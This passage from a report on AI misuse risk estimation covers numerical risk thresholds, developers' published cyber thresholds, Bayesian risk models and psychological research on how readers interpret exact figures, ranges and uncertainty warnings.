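- in the assessment, for example because testers did not bring out the model's full ability, or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past
- in the safeguards, which attackers may get round

The Code does not set the size of the margin, but companies must describe it in the report they send to the EU's AI Office before release.

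Experts' past accuracy could provide a basis for the margin. In the studies by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, experts' 80% ranges contained the truth only 68.1% of the time. If errors follow a normal curve, the ranges need to be about 29% wider to do so 80% of the time. If the experts in the running example were equally overconfident about all three factors, widening their ranges by 29% on the logarithmic scale would raise the mean from 2.7 to about 5 in 10,000 and the 95th percentile from 10 to about 19. Nobody has shown that experts on AI misuse are as overconfident as the ecologists and epidemiologists in those studies.

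Companies must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. Here too they can give a range or a probability distribution, but they must justify the forecast and describe its assumptions and uncertainties.

### Doubts about numerical limits

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, thinks limits on estimated risk are too hard to apply for now. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators have data and understand how aircraft fail. There is little historical data on AI, which may fail in new ways and affects society through interactions that are hard to model. The Forum adds that setting a limit requires hard choices between benefits and harms, and that developers should not make those choices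 alone.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes developers' risk estimates as more qualitative than those in nuclear engineering. When developers do give numbers, they often get them by consulting experts.

Forum members have an interest in this argument because they would have to obey any limit. But people who favour quantitative models share some of the doubts. The SaferAI team, for example, advises against basing decisions on its exact figures.

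The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held a workshop on the question at the AI Action Summit in February 2025. According to the organisers, participants said that AI risks are hard to estimate because AI systems keep changing and have many uses. They also worried that numbers can hide value judgements about how safe is safe enough. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed numerical limits for it.

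The history of the Reactor Safety Study partly supports that reply. Analysts produced probabilities before they had much experience of accidents, and the method stayed in use after the first overall figure was rejected. But the study could use failure data for parts such as pumps and valves, which don't try to defeat safety measures as criminals do. The Forum notes that AI developers have to consider deliberate misuse much more than aviation engineers do.

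### Moving the limit from risk to ability

Koessler and colleagues at GovAI propose that companies set a limit on risk but rely mainly on capability thresholds, because testers can measure ability more reliably than risk. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a system needs more safeguards.

In this method, a company sets an acceptable limit on risk and uses a risk model to find the abilities at which the risk would exceed it. Those abilities become the capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues recommend treating the limit as one consideration among several rather than a strict rule, and giving it more weight if risk estimates improve. They think such a limit would help companies spend their safety budgets consistently without locking them into particular safeguards too early.

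This approach still requires choosing a figure. Suppose that AI affects only step one in the running example, and that the other factors and the spread of every curve stay the same. The company wants to know how high the success rate at step one can go before the scenario reaches the limit of 2 successful attacks in 10,000 years. The answer depends on which figure the company compares with that limit.

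| Figure compared with the limit | Median success rate at step one when the scenario reaches the limit |
|---|---|
| Median | 4% |
| Mean | 1.5% |
| 95th percentile | 0.4% |

The panel's median for step one is 2%, so the system is below the capability threshold in the first case and above it in the other two. Once the company converts these rates into a test score, outsiders will see only the score. The company should therefore publish the risk limit and the figure it used, as well as the capability threshold.

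### What developers publish

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, examined the safety frameworks that AI companies had published by January 2026. These frameworks set out when a company will add safeguards or restrict a system. They found that the cyber thresholds generally lack explicit probabilities. Several contain numbers, but these describe costs, times or amounts of harm.

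| Company | What the framework describes | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" level: the system automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | None |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | None |
| Meta | Automated discovery and use of flaws that are hard for human experts to find | One month or more of an expert team's work |
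| Magic | Cheaper discovery of new flaws, or cheaper attacks on critical infrastructure | Cost falls at least tenfold |
| xAI | No cyber threshold yet, but a definition of catastrophic misuse | More than 100 deaths or 1 billion dollars of damage |

In an early version of its framework, OpenAI suggested that a system could be high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI later removed the figure, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why. Magic comes closest to giving a probability. It describes a scenario in which a talented computer science undergraduate has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure after three months and $1 million of computing.

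Jackson and colleagues criticise companies for using words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant" without defining them. They also object to thresholds that treat a system as safe just below a certain level of ability and risky just above it. Many frameworks also do not make clear whether they concern the system alone or the system used by an expert attacker.

Anthropic also rates some risks as "low" or "very low" in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. These words can't be compared with a numerical limit unless the company defines them. In the running example, a reader could reasonably call the median, the mean and the 95th percentile all "very low", since even the highest is only 1 in 1,000 a year, but only the median is below the threshold.

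Attaching a range of probabilities to each word would solve part of this problem. Touzet and colleagues point to the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats such as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact categories.

Some AI researchers have been adapting safety cases from other industries. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues note that safety cases aren't meant to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and they think safety cases should draw on risk models instead of replacing them.

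Companies also measure risk from different starting points. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider how much risk a system adds beyond the tools people already have, while Anthropic used the situation in 2023 as a fixed baseline for its initial assessments. The Frontier Model Forum warns that comparing each system with what is already available can lead to "risk creep". If ten systems each added 0.5 successful attacks per 10,000 years, each would stay under a limit of 2, but together they would add 5.

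### Proposals to bring probabilities back

Touzet and colleagues describe a system in which regulators would require developers to model risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. Developers would have to report uncertainty explicitly and allow for links between the steps of a scenario. The paper leaves the level of the limits to policymakers, who would also have to decide which figure to compare with each limit.

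All five industries that Touzet and colleagues studied, from nuclear power to finance, combine estimated probabilities with deterministic requirements. A deterministic requirement is a guarantee that a system will withstand a specified failure, regardless of how likely that failure is. Such a guarantee contains no probability, so no one has to choose a format for reporting one. But developers can't yet give strong guarantees for today's AI systems because they don't understand the systems' inner workings well enough. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into systems whose safety developers can prove.

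Jackson and colleagues want developers to use Bayesian networks, the linked diagrams that the SaferAI team also chose. Suppose the success rate at step one in the running example depends on whether AI can write expert-quality malicious code. The panel thinks there is a 20% chance that it can, and expects attackers to pass the step 10% of the time with expert code and 1% without it. The mean success rate is then 2.8%, as before.

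If new tests raise the chance of expert-quality code to 60%, the mean success rate becomes 6.4%, and the mean for the whole scenario rises from 2.7 to about 6 in 10,000. An analyst can also work backwards to find that the mean reaches the threshold of 2 in 10,000 when the chance of expert-quality code is about 12%. A developer could use that 12% figure to see how close a new system is to the threshold.

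The network can also combine expert judgement with data. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of observations, more if the expert is more confident. If an expert's estimate of 2% counts as 50 attempts and testers then see 5 successes in 100 real attempts, the combined estimate is 4%. If it counts as 500 attempts, the combined estimate is 2.5%. Weighting experts by their confidence calls for caution, because experts in the SaferAI study varied widely in how well their ranges reflected their distance from the group.

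Jackson and colleagues argue that distributions prevent the false precision of point estimates, but this is true only if the distributions are wide enough. The Reactor Safety Study published error bounds, and these were the part its reviewers were most certain was wrong. Jackson and colleagues also seem to overstate the comparison with Monte Carlo simulation. They write that simulation typically requires historical data, but the SaferAI team ran theirs on experts' ranges.

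Jackson and colleagues caution that a network needs regular updates to its structure as well as its numbers, and that there may not be enough data to support a detailed one. Some of the available data also come from security companies that may exaggerate threats to sell products. Agreement among experts would not be enough to validate a network, so Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether it would have predicted real incidents from earlier data.

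Two incidents from 2025 are possible test cases for a network's probabilities. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a group sponsored by the Chinese state used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. A network that had given such campaigns a very low probability would look suspect, but two incidents are too few to show whether its probabilities are accurate.

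## What readers infer from a number, a range or a curve

Readers can misunderstand a correctly calculated estimate. Psychologists have tested how people interpret exact numbers, ranges and verbal warnings about uncertainty, mostly using official statistics, pollution risks and mock intelligence reports. None of the experiments below asked people about harm from AI, so the findings apply to AI risk estimates only by analogy.

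### Exact numbers as a sign of confidence

Reporting the mean in the running example as 2.665 successful attacks per 10,000 years would be false precision, because the panel's 90% credible interval runs from 0.1 to 10.

People tend to take exact numbers as a sign that the source is sure. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested this in 2014. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers judged answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions. They thought the people who gave exact answers, such as 2,611 miles, were more confident than those who gave rounded ones, such as 2,600 miles. In a second experiment, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 163 people guessed the prices of items in a game. They saw suggestions from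 audience members, such as $60 or $63, and chose whose advice to take in later rounds. They preferred the people who had given more exact figures.

Zhang and Schwarz (2013) argue that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to give only as much detail as the speaker can support, so they rely more on detailed statements. If they doubt the speaker's expertise or honesty, the detail stops influencing them. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that precision may look like expertise unless it seems unwarranted. An exact estimate of AI risk is therefore most likely to mislead readers who trust the experts and don't know how little data the experts had.

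### Ranges and verbal warnings

Some analysts and journalists leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make the public trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. Participants read a short text containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the number, while others also saw a range or a statement that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. All of them rated on seven-point scales how uncertain the number seemed and how much they trusted it and the people who produced it.

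The table gives the average effect across the four experiments, compared with showing the number alone. Effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's ratings varied.

| Rating | Number with a range | Number with a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (no detectable effect) | −0.21 |

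Readers noticed the range but trusted the number only slightly less. The verbal warning lowered trust much more, perhaps because it gave readers no idea how wrong the number could be. Adding the word "estimated" had no detectable effect on trust or on how uncertain the number seemed.

One of the experiments compared several ways of writing a range. A range printed next to the central figure did not detectably reduce trust in the number. A range without a central figure, or a figure followed by a plus-or-minus sign, reduced trust by just over a third of a standard deviation. In another experiment, halving or doubling the range's width made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that readers without context could not tell whether a range was wide or narrow.

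The team also ran a trial on the BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Showing a range of 3.7% to 4.1% alongside the headline rate of 3.9% made the rate seem slightly more uncertain, by 0.19 standard deviations, but did not detectably affect trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

Estimates of AI harm are forecasts, and readers might treat forecasts differently from statistics about the present. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested both during the COVID-19 pandemic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In the first of two studies, 10,519 people in 12 countries read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a verbal warning lowered it by 0.26 points.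 The range had no significant effect on trust in the source.

In the second study, 2,309 people in the UK read about either the previous week's daily deaths or a forecast for the following week. Adding a range did not significantly change trust in either case, but a verbal warning lowered trust in the number by a quarter of a standard deviation. People thought the forecast was more uncertain than the current figure when they saw no warning, but they didn't trust it less.

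However, Kerr and colleagues cite another COVID-19 experiment in which people who saw projected deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number. The ranges in these experiments were also much narrower than those an AI risk model might produce. The widest range that van der Bles and colleagues showed in an article was a fall in unemployment of between 17,000 and 215,000. Its upper end was about 13 times its lower end, compared with 100 times in the running example. The experiments are therefore good evidence that an ordinary range does little damage to trust, but weaker evidence about a range covering several orders of magnitude.

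Words can also mislead when they replace a probability. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff internally gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable. The "low" and "very low" ratings that AI developers publish could cause the same misunderstanding.

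### Which end of a range people believe

Branden Johnson of New Jersey's environmental department and the psychologist Paul Slovic studied how people react to a range of risk estimates. Their report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment* (1994), describes an experiment with 180 people recruited through a university newspaper in Oregon. Each read an invented news story about a chemical that had leaked into drinking water from a waste site. The story put the added risk of cancer at either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Half the stories also said that the true risk could be as low as zero or as high as ten times the estimate.

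Of the readers who saw a single number and noticed that the story gave a risk, 48% said they had seen a range. Johnson and Slovic therefore also compared only the 92 people who had understood what they read. Of these, 34% of those who saw a range rated the risk as high, compared with 14% of those who saw a single number. Those who saw a range were also more likely to be somewhat or very worried (73% compared with 58%).

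Johnson and Slovic suggest that these readers gave more weight to the top of the range. The evidence is weak because people who noticed a range may have differed from those who noticed a single number, so the comparison is no longer fully random. But later surveys also suggest that people focus on the top. Johnson and Slovic (2003), in *Public Response to Uncertainty in Environmental Risk Estimates*, summarise their research on 949 Oregon volunteers and Johnson's survey of 213 people living near factories in New Jersey. About half of the Oregon respondents said they would believe the highest number was correct, but only 14% put the community's risk at or above the top of the range when asked to estimate it themselves. Agreement with a pessimistic statement may therefore exaggerate how pessimistic people are when they have to give a figure.

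Suspicion seems to explain part of this pessimism. Half of the Oregon respondents agreed that the government announces an environmental problem only if the risk is high. A lower end of zero also made people suspicious, and some commented that the risk was probably not zero. In New Jersey, where the estimates came from industry, 44% thought experts had given a range because they didn't know the risk, and 32% thought the company was trying to deceive the public, usually by making the risk look smaller. An AI developer that publishes a range for its own system may meet similar suspicion.

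The results were more mixed than the 2003 summary suggests when it describes the public as wary of ranges. Across the studies, at least as many people thought a range made the source look honest or competent as thought the opposite, and sometimes twice as many. In the 1994 experiment, 66% of the people who recognised the range said discussing it made the agency seem more honest, while 34% said it made the agency seem less competent. A focus group member described this combination of honesty and incompetence as "the honest imbeciles".

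Readers also thought an estimate of 1 in a million was more preliminary than one of 1 in 1,000. However, people who saw the 1-in-a-million figure without a range were more likely than others to think the government knew the risk precisely. A very low estimate given without a range could therefore seem provisional to some readers and exact to others.

### The shape readers imagine inside a range

A reader who accepts a range still has to decide which values inside it are likely. A credible interval usually comes from a curve, but its two end points don't show the curve's shape. In three studies, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), *At Home on the Range?*, found that people differ substantially in the distribution they imagine behind a range. Participants reacted similarly whether the uncertain quantity was a probability or an outcome, so readers probably also imagine different distributions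 behind ranges for probabilities of harm.

*Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports that highly numerate participants made more accurate estimates overall, but were more likely to mistakenly treat all the values in an interval as roughly equally probable. Two studies in *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) found that what readers want to be true can also affect the shape of the distribution they imagine. An ambiguous range for AI risk could therefore leave both supporters and opponents of a system's release more convinced that they are right.

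The running example shows how much the imagined shape matters. Suppose a report gives only the 90% credible interval, 0.1 to 10 successful attacks per 10,000 years, and the threshold is 2. The table compares the panel's curve with several shapes a reader might imagine.

| What the reader assumes | Average rate | Chance that the rate is above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's lognormal curve | 2.7 | 31% |
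| All values from 0.1 to 10 are equally likely | 5 | 81% |
| The middle is most likely, falling steadily to zero at both ends | 5 | 93% |
| 1 is most likely, falling steadily to zero at both ends | 3.7 | 72% |
| The highest value is correct | 10 | 100% |
| The lowest value is correct | 0.1 | 0% |

A reader who favours the middle of the range makes a larger error than one who treats all the values as equally likely, because the panel puts most of the probability near the bottom. The fourth row shows what might happen if the report also gave the median of 1 and the reader took it as the most likely value. The reader's average would be closer to the panel's, but the reader would still think the system was probably over the threshold, while the panel thinks it is probably under.

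Drawing the range on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same length, could help. A reader who assumed every point on that line was equally likely would get an average of about 2.1 and a 35% chance of exceeding the threshold, close to the panel's figures. But many readers aren't used to such scales, and someone who overlooked the labels would misjudge how far apart the ends are.

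Readers make a mistake if they imagine any distribution over an imprecise probability, such as the panel's 2.7 to 19 in 10,000, because the panel declined to say whether some values in that range are more likely than others.

Showing the whole curve would spare readers who understand it from guessing which values in the range are more likely. Johnson and Slovic showed one focus group a bell-shaped curve for the risk from the waste site. Most members found it more useful than a plain graphic of the range, which they had taken to mean that all the values were equally likely. Some found it confusing, and one thought that such a wide curve was acceptable only if the results were preliminary. The risk also seemed higher to the group when a bar chart placed the same 1-in-1,000 estimate further up. One small group of young, educated people can't show how the public or officials would react. In the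 experiment with 180 people, adding a simple graphic to the story lowered the information's average trustworthiness rating from 3.84 to 3.31 on a seven-point scale.

### Forecasts of attacks

Intelligence forecasts concern deliberate attacks and depend on judgement, so they resemble AI risk estimates more closely than unemployment figures do. *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) reports three studies in which participants read mock forecasts, each with a description of the evidence and a probability. Participants responded to the extra uncertainty that a range conveyed. In one study, they found a range more useful for decisions when the probability was higher and a single number more useful when it was lower.

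In another part of the research, participants judged forecasts in hindsight. They tended to blame forecasters less, and find them more credible, if the forecast had been a range. This gives analysts a selfish reason to publish ranges, because a wide range is hard to prove wrong. The threshold rules discussed earlier create the opposite incentive, because requiring the top of a range to pass encourages experts to make it narrow.

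A risk model also describes how an attack would happen, and that story can influence readers more than the number does. In *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann (2007) gave people simulated forecasts of terrorist attacks. The description of the evidence affected their sense of the risk more than the stated probability did. People who were better with numbers relied more on the probability and less on the story. Two later studies, reported in *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers* (Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters, 2009), found that less numerate people gave higher estimates of risk overall.

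A detailed account of how criminals could break into a hospital's network may alarm many readers even when the report gives the attack a very low probability. Listing the steps makes the attack easier to picture, although each extra step that must succeed makes it less likely.

### Do exact forecasts contain more information?

The experiments so far concern what readers think an exact number means, but whether the extra precision is real depends on the forecasters. Friedman and colleagues tested forecasters' precision with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers gave percentages for 380 questions, such as who would win the 2012 Russian presidential election.

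Friedman and colleagues rounded each percentage as if the forecaster had used a coarser scale. With three equal bins, for example, a forecast of 90% falls in the top bin and becomes 83.3%, the bin's midpoint. They then compared the Brier scores, which penalize squared error, before and after rounding. If the exact percentages had added no information, rounding would not have made the scores worse.

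The table shows how much the median penalty grew.

| Rounding | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two bins, as in "we judge that it will" or "won't" | 22.1% | 141.7% |
| Three bins, as in low, medium and high | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Seven equal bins | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Seven phrases from official US intelligence guidelines | 0.9% | 1.7% |

Rounding therefore reduced accuracy most for the most accurate forecasters. Their percentage losses are large partly because their original penalties were small. The official phrases probably reduced accuracy less than seven equal bins because they keep narrow bins for probabilities near 0 and 100%, where superforecasters gained much of their extra accuracy. An hour's training in probability and working in a team both helped forecasters make finer distinctions, but education and numeracy made little difference.

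This is strong evidence that some people's judgements about politics contain more detail than words such as "likely" can express. It is much weaker evidence that experts can distinguish between tiny probabilities of unprecedented harm.

The forecasts were short-term, made on average 76 days before the question closed, and every question had a recorded answer. Volunteers who answered more questions also made finer distinctions. This may be partly statistical, since more forecasts make small losses easier to detect, and partly the result of practice. Experts on catastrophic AI misuse have no such record of answers to learn from.

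The average superforecaster could reliably divide the range from 0 to 100% into about 11 bins, each roughly nine percentage points wide. The mode, median, mean and 95th percentile in the running example are all at or below 0.1%, so they would fall in the same bin. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below 14% or above 86% to the middle of their bin, the mean penalty for all forecasters rose by 3.4%, but the median fell by 0.5%. For superforecasters, the median rose by 32%. An organiser can identify superforecasters only from their past results.

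Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, when discussing a related paper led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, that the gains in accuracy were especially large for very rare events. But "rare" events in a tournament still happen often enough, across hundreds of questions, to affect the scores. Suppose one panel put the annual attack rate at 1 in 10,000 and another at 2.7 in 10,000. Even with 10,000 years of records, a judge who sided with the second panel if there had been two or more attacks, and with the first otherwise, would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

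Even so, rounding an uncertain number adds an error to the uncertainty already there. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, describes someone assessing famine prevention in South Sudan who rounds a 12% risk to 10%, so every later calculation uses a figure that is a sixth too low. In the running example, rounding the means of the three factors to one significant figure gives 0.1, 0.03 and 0.07. Their product is 2.1 in 10,000 instead of 2.7, and the cut needed to meet the threshold falls from 25% to 5%. Rounding the result to the nearest power of ten gives 1 in 10,000, which meets the threshold.

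Lewis suggests keeping the number and describing its resilience, meaning how much the estimate would probably change with more evidence. An analyst can round to "about 3 in 10,000" in a summary, so that readers don't take extra digits as a sign that more is known, and use the unrounded figures for calculations and for comparison with the threshold.

### Presenting an estimate

These findings suggest several practical choices, although the experiments did not test them on AI risk reports.

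**A summary should start with the figure that the decision depends on, and name it.** If a rule limits the mean, the summary should start with the mean and call it the average of the panel's estimates. The name matters because the mean and the median are on opposite sides of the threshold in the running example, though the experiments above didn't test whether readers understand the difference between them. Naming the figure also lets readers compare it with others, such as the median in the GovAI worm survey and the mean in the MIT-led Delphi study.

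**A report should give a central figure with every range and explain what the ends mean.** The central figure protects trust, but the table of imagined shapes shows that it doesn't tell readers where most of the probability lies. The report should also give the chance that the true value is above the threshold and the chance that it is above the top of the range, so that readers don't have to work these out from a shape they have imagined. The lower end should be zero only if the experts can't rule zero out.

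Words are more useful for explaining numbers than for replacing them. A vague warning that the figure "could be higher or lower" reduces trust more than a range does and gives less information. *Making sense of uncertainty* (Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reports that labels such as "high uncertainty" can help readers notice information they would otherwise miss. But some participants gave the labels too much weight and made choices that conflicted with their own values, and people answered questions about specific outcomes better with numerical ranges.

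A report that describes an attack in detail should also describe what usually stops such an attack and give the probability in the same place, because many readers will judge how likely the attack is from the description.

For the running example, a summary that follows this advice might read:

> The panel's average estimate is about 3 successful attacks per 10,000 years, which is above the limit of 2. The true rate is probably lower, and there is a 69% chance it is within the limit. The average is higher because the panel could not rule out much higher rates, including a 5% chance of more than 10 attacks. These figures assume that the number of attempts and the success of each step are unrelated. If they tend to rise together, the average could be as high as 19.

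The summary is longer than a single number. Some readers will find it odd that a system can fail the test when its true rate is probably within the limit, so the third sentence explains why.

Before publishing such a summary, an organisation could test it by asking a few officials whether the system is over the limit, how likely that is, and which value they believe. In Johnson and Slovic's experiments, roughly a fifth of readers did not notice that the story gave a risk at all, even though they could look back at it while answering.
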